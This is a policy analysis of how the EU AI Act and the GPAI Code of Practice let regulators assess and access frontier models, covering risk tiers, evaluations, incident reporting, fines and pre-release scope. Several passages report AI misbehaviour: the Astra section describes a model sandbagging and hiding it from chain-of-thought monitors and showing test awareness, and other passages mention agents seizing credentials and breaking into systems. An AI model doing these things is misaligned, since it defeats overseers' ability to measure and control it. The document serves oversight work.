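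The provider must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It might put the chance of such an attack at 2–10% a year and the damage at €100–500 million, which gives an expected loss of €2–50 million a year. A range this wide is little help in reaching a decision. The Code also accepts verbal ratings such as "moderate", and in practice the tiers are likely to determine the outcome in more cases than the estimates do.

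The Code requires a safety margin, so a result of 14% is not enough by itself to place the model below tier 2. The provider in this example uses the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, a range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, because the score could be low by chance. It then multiplies that figure by 1.5, because real attackers may have more computing power than the testers had and the model may improve after the test.

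| Test (illustrative figures) | Successful attacks | Upper end of range | After multiplying by 1.5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters off | 14 of 100 | 22.1% | 33.2% | 20% for tier 2 |
| Safeguards on, first round | 6 of 100 | 12.5% | 18.7% | 5% |
| Safeguards on, second round | 2 of 300 | 2.4% | 3.6% | 5% |

With the margin included, the model counts as tier 2, and its safeguards fail the first round of tests. A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This provider trains the model to refuse more attacks, adds a second filter and reserves the most advanced cyber functions for vetted security companies. The safeguards pass the second round, and the provider releases the model.

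The second round needed 300 attempts because 100 would have been too few. Even if none of the 100 had succeeded, the upper end of the range would have been 3.7%, or 5.5% after the multiplication, and the model would have failed. A provider that tests little should therefore find it harder to show that its model is safe, but only if its margin accounts for sample size.

The provider itself chose the 20%, the 5% and the 1.5. If it had compared the raw score of 14% with the limit, it could have released the model as tier 1 with no extra safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin and a justification for it, but does not specify a figure.

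It also matters who inside the company makes this decision. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the Commission published in October, interprets the Code's commitment on responsibility and turns it into a checklist. Signatories must assign four roles: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. One thing a company can do to meet this commitment is give the monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. In the hospital example, that executive would be a better choice to set the multiplier than the head of product, who wants to launch.

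### What the AI Office receives

The provider must send the AI Office its framework within five business days of approving it. It must also supply a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, explaining why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins the provider used, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. In the hospital example, the justification might no longer hold if someone published a reliable way around the filters.

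The Code also requires all test results relevant to the risks, the scoring method, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, though the AI Office can ask for many more. Five samples would be too few to catch rare misbehaviour reliably. In the hospital example, a behaviour that appears in 2% of attempts would be missing from five random samples about 90% of the time.

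The Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it believes the provider is acting in good faith and receives an interim version without delay. A provider generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. It may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

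### Outside evaluators and when a provider can do without them

A provider's own testers work for a company that wants to release the model, so the Code also requires evaluations by qualified outsiders. These evaluators must be independent of the provider in their finances and management, and free to reach their own conclusions. The provider must give them adequate access, information, computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

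Under one of the two exceptions, a provider can do without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the provider must not foresee any materially different scenario. This spares companies from paying for the same tests again after a small update.

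The exception has weak points, however. A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 and the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Small increases could also add up if each new model became the reference for the next, which the Code does not expressly forbid. An official who sees this exception used in a Model Report should ask which model was the reference and when it was last fully tested.

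After a model's release, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, the provider must give enough independent evaluators access, free of charge, to the model's most capable version, any chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The Commission can also test models itself, under the Act rather than the Code.

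Real-world use of a model can reveal what tests before its release missed. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at a taskforce meeting in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could complement those tests.

### Protecting the weights

Every safeguard in the hospital example fails if the criminals steal the weights and run the model themselves. A signatory therefore has to define a security goal by stating which attackers its defences should withstand.

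The Code defines "non-state external threats" as roughly equivalent to a team of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. They have substantial attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The provider's security goal must also cover insiders and any other attackers the provider expects. A foreign intelligence service could easily spend more than €1 million, and the Code leaves the provider to decide whether to expect an attack from one.

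Under the Code, insiders include AI models, a definition that would cover agents like those that obtained administrator credentials at OpenAI in July. Providers have to isolate models from other systems, encrypt stored weights, keep a register of every copy, and run background checks on staff who could access them. Providers may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

These duties end once the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They also do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

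### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines, which normally run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

| What the incident led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying its own weights out of storage | 5 days |
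| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

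The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches appears to go further than the Act. Article 3(49) does not list a cybersecurity breach as a serious incident in its own right, and the Code gives the Act's definitions precedence over its own. If an agent broke into a public data portal and did little damage, a provider could argue that it had nothing to report. An official could reply that a signatory accepted the deadline voluntarily, but the Act's definition would still be an obstacle to a fine.

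The deadlines also don't start until the company notices the incident. Anthropic, for example, discovered its January case only in August. The Code requires signatories to watch for incidents, including through media reports and incident databases, but if a five-day limit starts on discovery, the report can still come seven months after the event.

### GPT-6 Astra and the counting of refusals

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a system card, a public account of how it had tested the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes many of the same steps as the confidential Model Report that the Code requires, though it is not that report.

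For cyber offence, OpenAI placed Astra in its highest category, "Critical", which covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. In one test, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra then broke into the official release after another 12 hours.

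In independent tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because "many" does not specify a number, OpenAI had to judge whether this evidence was enough, and it chose the more cautious rating.

In the biology tests, Astra often refuses dangerous questions, and a refusal does not show whether it could have answered correctly. OpenAI counted refusals as successes in the tests for its "High" category, to get a deliberately high estimate of what the model could do.

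Astra scored 63.3% on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, or 90% with refusals counted as successes. These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions, which would make the score 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra is therefore above OpenAI's 80% threshold if refusals are excluded or counted as successes, but below it if they are counted as failures.

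OpenAI's method is the safest of the three for deciding whether to release a model, because it is more likely to lead to unnecessary precautions than to missed dangers. But it makes models hard to compare, because a model that refuses more gets a higher score even without more knowledge. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's results to the model's safety training.

The same method could become unsafe under the Code's exception for similar models. Suppose Astra's 90% became the reference score. A later model that answered 52 of the 60 questions correctly and refused none would score 87%. It would look no more dangerous than Astra on this test, even though it gave 14 more correct answers.

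A better way to measure capability is to test a version of the model trained to answer everything, as OpenAI did for its harder biology tests. An official who receives refusal-adjusted scores should ask for the results from that version and for the number of refusals.

### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

Monitoring a model's chain of thought became less reliable with Astra. OpenAI asked models to write their reasoning in odd ways, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can control its written reasoning in this way can also leave out incriminating thoughts.

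OpenAI then told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both models lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to underperform, a drop that could easily move a model below a risk tier. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

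The company released Astra anyway and gave several reasons. The worst results came from tests in which the company had told the model to evade monitoring. Astra also seemed unable to hide long reasoning inside innocent text, and in sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught almost everything. The main reason was that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test with a tempting decoy system, Sol tried to break in 59.6% of the time and Astra never did.

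The last reason is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI relies on Astra's good behaviour in tests to compensate for weaker monitoring, and monitoring is one of the ways to find out whether that behaviour is genuine. In a simulation based on coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test results therefore deserve a wider margin for error than before, although none of this is evidence that Astra was pretending.

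Outside testing was inconclusive. AISI found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take humans about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and did not test whether the model actually evades monitors.

The Code does not forbid such a release. It lists reasoning that is harder for people to read as an example of a change providers should report to the AI Office, and it requires their safety margin to allow for sandbagging. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well, but it did not say where the limit lies. An official could ask for that figure.

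### Who should set the criteria

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) discusses both decisions about Astra. It argues that providers decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that the AI Office then judges them by criteria they largely wrote themselves. Many of these decisions look technical but depend on values. Counting refusals as successes, for instance, reflects a view that it is worse to miss a dangerous ability than to see one that isn't there.

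The Code is somewhat stronger than this criticism suggests. A signatory must tell the AI Office how it scored its evaluations and justify its criteria, so if OpenAI relies on the Code, it could not lawfully withhold from the Office how it treats refusals. But Martino Lena is right that the Code does not define an adequate justification. METR (2025) illustrates this indirectly. It published a template for a safety framework, drawn mainly from the Code, and warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

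The obvious remedy is for the regulator to set the limits, but there is good evidence for the usual objection that fixed standards would soon be out of date. OpenAI has retired two of its older cyber tests because they had become too easy. The chapter's expert drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years. At the doubling rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete would grow about 34-fold between reviews.

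Martino Lena accepts that fixed standards may be the wrong target and proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which providers have to make value judgements. Each provider would record what it decided at each point and why. The Office could then compare providers and question the ones that stand out. This would make bad decisions easier to spot, though it would not prevent them.

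The AI Office could go further without setting thresholds, which go out of date faster than methods of measurement. It could require every provider to state its safety margin as a number and to report scores in three ways, with refusals counted as failures, counted as successes, and excluded. The Code is already this specific about security, where it describes ten attackers with €1 million.

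## Choosing a legal route to access

A provider that follows the Code of Practice sends the AI Office its own report on its own tests. An official who doubts that report can ask the provider for more information, demand documents, demand access to the model or, in an extreme case, have the Commission take the model off the market. The AI Act sets a different legal standard for each step.

| Route | Legal test | If the provider refuses |
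|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | None, only the provider's consent | No penalty |
| Structured dialogue | None | No penalty, but a formal demand may follow |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Act requires the document, or the information is necessary to assess compliance | Fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Earlier answers are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Fine |
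| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; orders to reduce a systemic risk also need an evaluation that raised serious concern | Fine |

### Voluntary access and structured dialogue

Voluntary access does not require suspicion, classification or systemic risk. The Commission can use its formal powers under Article 91 to assess a provider's compliance, and under Article 92 to assess compliance or investigate a systemic risk. Neither article fits well if an authority mainly wants hospitals to repair their software before attackers get a similar model. A voluntary agreement with the provider is a better basis for that.

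But the company decides when access begins. ENISA got to test Mythos 5 about three months after the first approved partners, Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give AISI access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, before releasing it. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic was free to make both decisions and is largely free to reverse them.

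The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before it uses any of its formal powers. If the Office plans to demand access, the dialogue covers the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This helps officials draft the demand, because outsiders often don't know which versions of a model exist or what the provider calls them. The Office can skip the dialogue, and probably should if it fears that a warning would give the provider time to clean up its records.

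### Requests for information

Under the current text of Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55 without further justification, but it can request additional information only if that information is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Questions about hacking ability are hard to justify on this basis for a model outside the strictest class, because the provider has no duty to test for that ability.

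The Commission's request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing a request even if the provider has broken no other rule, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request, if the panel needs the information for its own tasks and the request is proportionate.

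A precise request is harder to evade. An official might first ask for a list of every cyber test the provider ran on a model, including those it abandoned, and then choose which transcripts to see. Tips from insiders can also make requests more precise. If a whistleblower gives the date of an unreported test, the official can ask for that specific test. The Commission has reportedly opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as well as complaint procedures for the public and for companies that build on a model.

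Article 91 lets regulators obtain only documents and answers, so they cannot use it to find out what a model can do without filters if the provider never measured this.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

The AI Office can then test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds:

1. to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
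2. to investigate systemic risks at EU level from models in the strictest class.

The compliance ground covers every general-purpose model, but the Commission can use it only after requesting information and finding the answers inadequate. The risk ground requires no earlier request, but it covers only models with systemic risk. If a provider later shows that its model does not belong in that class, the Commission can no longer rely on this ground. An official who has already received incomplete answers should therefore cite both grounds.

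The compliance ground is of limited use for a dangerous model outside the systemic-risk class, such as a specialised one trained with little computation, because the provider's duties concern documentation and copyright. The Commission would have to designate the model before investigating the risk.

Neither ground requires proof that the danger exists, since an evaluation is meant to find that out. The Commission must meet a higher standard if it later wants to order changes.

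### The scientific panel's qualified alert

An alert from the scientific panel can prompt an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the strictest class. The second ground allows the panel to draw attention to powerful models that fall below the compute threshold.

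*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu, dates the Commission's appointment of the panel to 1 June 2026. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require at least a simple majority for an alert, which would be 31 votes if all 60 members voted. The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface. The alert must identify the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give reasons.

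Under Article 90(2), the Commission "may" use its powers after receiving an alert from independent experts and informing the AI Board. *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but a recital cannot turn this option into a duty. The Commission also does not have to wait for an alert, because Article 92 mentions alerts only as one typical reason to investigate. Alerts are mainly useful as evidence. If a provider went to court, a reasoned alert would help the Commission show that its suspicion was reasonable.

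### What a demand for access must specify

A demand for access under Article 92 must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for not complying. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which has applied since 10 August 2026. The European Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, the components of the model and the conditions of access. It may also set minimum connection speeds, so that a provider cannot formally comply by offering access too slow for testing.

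The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. It can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and everything the provider's own employees can use. Testers may inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the draft for its "much-needed legal certainty". Article 92 names only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means", so without the draft's details a provider might have argued that the article did not cover weights.

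The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, pick from a standing list or use a procurement procedure. When it assesses independence, it must consider contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is a problem because many of the best testers work with the companies. Irregular and SecureBio, for instance, both tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, but a provider can object to an appointment and could cite them as grounds.

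A provider can challenge a decision requiring access in the EU courts. Under the EU treaties, a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision, so the provider must still provide access to its model unless a judge orders otherwise.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may require a provider to take. The first is to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. The second is to reduce a risk, if an evaluation "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The third is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

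The list leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a provider protects its model weights poorly, the Commission can fine it for breaching that article. But the Commission must evaluate the model before it can order better protection as a risk-reducing measure, so access is a legal precondition for some remedies.

Article 93 sets no separate test for a recall. On a literal reading, the Commission could recall a model without evaluating it, but would have to evaluate it before ordering a lesser measure such as an extra filter. Under the principle of proportionality, a court would probably demand strong evidence for a recall. According to a recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces, providers should also have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. These include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except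 in urgent cases.

The implementing regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. The Commission can block a model from the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A provider might object that the AI Act does not mention interim measures for models and that an implementing regulation cannot create new powers. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. No court is known to have decided the point.

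A milder outcome is possible if, during a structured dialogue, a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make them binding and close the matter. This is attractive for a small office because a company is less likely to fight a remedy in court if it proposed the remedy itself, although someone still has to check that the company keeps its commitments.

### Fines

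Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

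To fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, refused information or supplied false information, ignored a measure, or refused access to a model. Before deciding, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to answer in no more than 50 pages. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

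The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a request for access, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, plus any time spent in court.

Under these rules, the Commission can punish a refusal more easily than it can overcome one. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention periodic penalty payments, which under other EU laws increase each day a company refuses to comply. But Article 101 sets no rate for these payments and does not clearly grant the power to impose them. A rich company could therefore accept a fine in exchange for a few months' delay, although the Commission could respond by restricting the model.

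### What each kind of access reveals

The choice of access should follow from the question the official wants to answer.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves and whether its safeguards work | Abilities behind filters and refusals |
| Version without safeguards | What an attacker could do after getting past them | How hard it is to get past them |
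| Reasoning records | Why a model acted, and signs of cheating | Anything the model did not write down |
| Model weights | Hidden abilities, and how easily retraining removes safeguards | How the company uses and guards the model |
| Source code | What training rewarded, and how filters and monitors work | Most of what the model learned |
| Staff and internal logs | Incidents, internal use and abandoned tests | Whatever nobody noticed or recorded |

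Officials need no legal power to use a **public interface**, because they can buy access like any other customer. It is the right route for testing safeguards, since criminals who use it face the same ones. But the provider may recognise the authority's account, and can replace the model halfway through the tests.

A **version without safeguards** may mean a model with its filters switched off or one trained to refuse less. Filters are separate programs that block certain requests, while refusals come from the model itself, so reducing them requires training. If a regulator's demand mentions only filters, the provider could supply a model that still refuses most of the test requests.

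Access to weights matters most when a model may have a hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment used a single model with an artificial goal, and it does not show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

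In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group of researchers trained several models to underperform deliberately, and another tried to identify them. Testers who could only query the models failed when a model imitated a weaker one convincingly. Examining the models' internal signals seemed more promising but produced false alarms. Brief retraining worked better, and a single correct example of the task was enough to restore the hidden ability. But retraining also improved some honest models, so it was more useful for measuring ability than for proving deception.

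Retraining also shows how durable a safeguard is. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) were able to undo the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models within 16 steps of further training. A tester who only asked these models questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Instead of giving an authority a copy of the weights, a provider can offer an interface that lets testers retrain the model and read its internal signals while the weights stay on the provider's computers. An interface is less flexible than a copy, and testers have to trust that it does what the provider claims, but it should be enough for most questions.

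**Source code** is less informative for an AI model than for ordinary software, because a model's abilities lie mostly in its weights. Nobody can tell from the code that defines a model's structure whether it can hack into a bank's systems. The training code is more useful because it can show whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. A filter's code might show why the filter stopped working.

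METR got its most important findings at OpenAI from staff and internal logs, but Article 92 concerns access to a model. The right to employee-level access means using what employees can use, which is different from questioning them, and the articles on models contain no express power to interview staff or search offices. An official who wants incident logs should therefore send a request under Article 91 alongside the demand for access, and put questions to engineers in writing or in a structured dialogue.

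### A sample request

Suppose a provider has released a model, M, in the strictest class. Two security companies report that M found previously unknown flaws in software that many European hospitals use. The provider ran all its own tests with the filters on. The AI Office sent a request under Article 91, and the provider left the test transcripts out of its answer. The Office then consulted the Board. An outline of the Commission's decision might look like this, with illustrative figures.

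| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 92(1)(b), because M is a model with systemic risk; Article 92(1)(a), because the provider's answer was incomplete |
| Purpose | To find out whether M can take over a simulated hospital network without human help, and whether its safeguards prevent customers from using it to do so |
| Reasons | The two security companies' reports and the missing transcripts |
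| Scope | The customers' version, the same version with filters off, and a version trained not to refuse cyber tasks; full reasoning records for all three; retraining through an interface on the provider's computers |
| Capacity | At least 5,000 tokens a second in total, with no changes to the model during the tests |
| Period | Access begins within 10 working days and lasts six weeks |
| Safeguards | A closed test network, live monitoring by the testers, no copy of the weights, and private notice of any new flaws to the software's makers |
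| Penalty | The fines in Article 101 for failing to provide access |

The test plan determines how much capacity the testers need. They want 40 attempts on each of two simulated networks with the filters off. Each attempt may use 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for Mythos Preview, so the 80 attempts could use up to 8 billion tokens. At 5,000 tokens a second, that would take about 18.5 days of continuous running, which leaves time in the six weeks to test the other versions. At 500 tokens a second, it would take about half a year.

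If M failed all forty attempts on a network, its true success rate there could still be almost 9%, using the same 95% range as in the hospital example under the Code. More attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but the testers would need a faster connection or a longer period.

The request excludes the weights and the training code because neither is needed to measure what M can do on a network. This makes the request easier to defend as proportionate and gives the provider less reason to sue. If M's score were suspiciously low and retraining then raised it sharply, the Commission could request broader access in a second decision.

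The European Commission's rules allow it to require the provider to switch off logging of the tests where necessary to protect them. Otherwise the provider could study the test questions and train its next model to pass. But without logs, nobody at the provider will notice if an agent escapes. The testers therefore need their own live monitoring, which AISI lacked in its July 2026 test, and someone on duty who can stop a run. The provider might also record the amount of traffic but not its content.

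The AI Act sets no standard period for access. The Commission must weigh the urgency against the provider's interests, and it can extend a deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons. Periods start on the working day after notification. If the provider received this decision on Monday 1 February 2027, it would have until 15 February to provide access to the model.

Suppose M takes over the network in 12 of 40 attempts with its filters off, but the customers' version never succeeds. The Commission might then accept a binding commitment to keep the filters in place and test them every month. If the customers' version succeeded even a few times, the Commission could much more easily argue that the concern is serious and substantiated, and it could order stronger safeguards.

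### Objections to compulsory access

Companies fear that an authority will leak their secrets. This fear is reasonable for model weights, because a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Testing on the provider's own computers removes most of this danger. Trade secrets are harder to protect because testers will remember what they have seen. The experts that the Commission appoints must keep information confidential and maintain security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss them if they do not.

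Secrets can also leak during proceedings. A provider that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, some of which may come from a competitor. Under the implementing regulation, only named outside lawyers and experts normally see the unredacted documents, and they must not share them with the provider. A company that volunteers documents accepts this kind of disclosure, so it should mark its secrets first.

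Article 92 does not suspend sales during testing, so a provider has little basis for arguing that an evaluation will hold up its product. Only a measure under Article 93 or an interim measure can suspend sales. The authority has more reason to complain about delay. In the sample case, the request for documents, the consultation of the Board, the ten working days and the six weeks of testing could easily take four months. By then, criminals could already have a comparable tool, going by AISI's estimate of how quickly open models catch up. Voluntary access is therefore better for urgent defensive work, even if it is shallower.

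AISI, METR and several private companies already test frontier models, and another set of similar cyber tests may add little. The Commission can avoid much of this duplication by using Article 91 to obtain outside evaluators' reports from the provider and repeating only a sample of the tests. But earlier tests don't always settle the legal question. AISI could not finish testing Astra as an agent, for example, and no foreign institute has to check whether a company complies with European law. The Commission may also need to defend the results in court, so it would have to know exactly how the testers produced them.

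The shortage of staff is a more serious problem, because legal drafting cannot solve it. Stan put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people in July 2026. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 staff, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office. The two figures may not count the same people, but the difference hardly matters here. Most of the Office's safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

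If evaluating M took six people eight weeks, including preparation, 36 people doing nothing else could run six such evaluations at once. With half of them busy reading Model Reports and answering providers, the unit could run three at a time, or about 19 a year. That would be enough to test the leading models once, but not every important update. In October, Virkkunen said that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing needed highly qualified specialists and enough time, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). Outside experts can add capacity, but Office staff still have to choose them, brief them and judge their work.

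Compulsion can also damage cooperation, since engineers who fear a fine may answer through lawyers and volunteer nothing. But purely voluntary access has a worse defect, because the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse. A company that cooperates may still set limits, as OpenAI did when it fixed the dates that METR could investigate. An authority with legal powers can set the dates itself. The sensible course is probably to ask first, set a short deadline for agreement, and have a formal decision ready if the company stalls.

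### Hungary's proposal for teams inside the laboratories

All the formal routes begin with a specific demand to a provider, and each evaluation eventually ends. Hungary has proposed more permanent access. In an informal discussion paper published in October 2026, it suggested a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST), a group of EU experts who would take part in companies' development and testing of models. They would assess risks and could slow or stop development of models they considered too dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea in Brussels on 1 December (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). He argued that voluntary commitments by developers were not enough and that the EU could act far more effectively than individual countries.

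Stationing officials in laboratories with the power to halt training runs would probably require new legislation. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a particular model on stated grounds, but it doesn't grant a standing right to be present in a laboratory. Article 93 covers a model's availability on the market and gives no power to halt a training run. Many of the laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials have no authority to enter them. The EU could make admission a condition of selling in Europe, but a company might then release its best models elsewhere first.

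Placing two experts at each of the 5 to 15 companies that the Code's drafters had in mind would take 10 to 30 people, compared with 36 in the whole unit that evaluates models. The experts might also come to share the outlook of the engineers they sit beside. Regular rotation would reduce that risk, but it would remove people just as they had learned how a company works.

The advantage of permanent teams is that they can act sooner. OpenAI's agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI restarted its experiments soon afterwards, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. Under the current rules, the Commission would have had to learn of the outage before it could ask about it. An EU expert on site could have questioned the restart and, with the powers Hungary proposes, delayed it.

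## Whether the law reaches models before release

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If an EU official had heard in early July that those agents were exchanging messages, the official would first have had to establish whether the AI Act covered the model. Most duties for general-purpose models depend on the model being placed on the market, and the Act excludes the research and testing that come before that. But several other provisions make little sense unless some duties start earlier, and the Commission maintains that some do.

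### The texts that exclude research

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, quotes the article in its analysis of the Act and concludes that the exemption covers planning, pre-training (the first large training run) and post-training (the later stages that improve the model).

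The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), quoted in Open Future's (2025) response to a Commission consultation, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Such a model is not legally a general-purpose AI model, so none of the duties in Articles 53 to 55 apply to it.

Both exclusions end when a system or model is placed on the market, which Article 3(9) defines as "first making available" it on the EU market. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and supply normally requires a recipient. The Act's definition of a provider depends on the same event. Read literally, the Act gives a company no duties for a model until the company has supplied it to somebody in the EU.

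The Act has a second trigger for AI systems, "putting into service", which includes a company's own use of a system in the EU. It has no such trigger for models.

### The texts that point the other way

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the compute threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. This suggests that the Act covers models before release, since it would be odd to require notice about something the Act does not yet cover. A company could reply that the notice only helps the Commission plan and that no other duty applies until release.

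Article 55 is stronger evidence that the law applies before release. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its marketing and use. Most development is finished by release, so a duty that began then would come too late to reduce the risks it creates. Under Recital 114, providers should also evaluate models "in particular prior to" their first placing on the market.

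Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run. In September 2026 the Commission told Tech Policy Press that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission's position contradicts Apollo Research's conclusion about pre-training.

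The Code of Practice follows the Commission's view. Signatories must approve their safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, run lighter tests at set points during development, and protect the model throughout its life. But the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's scope.

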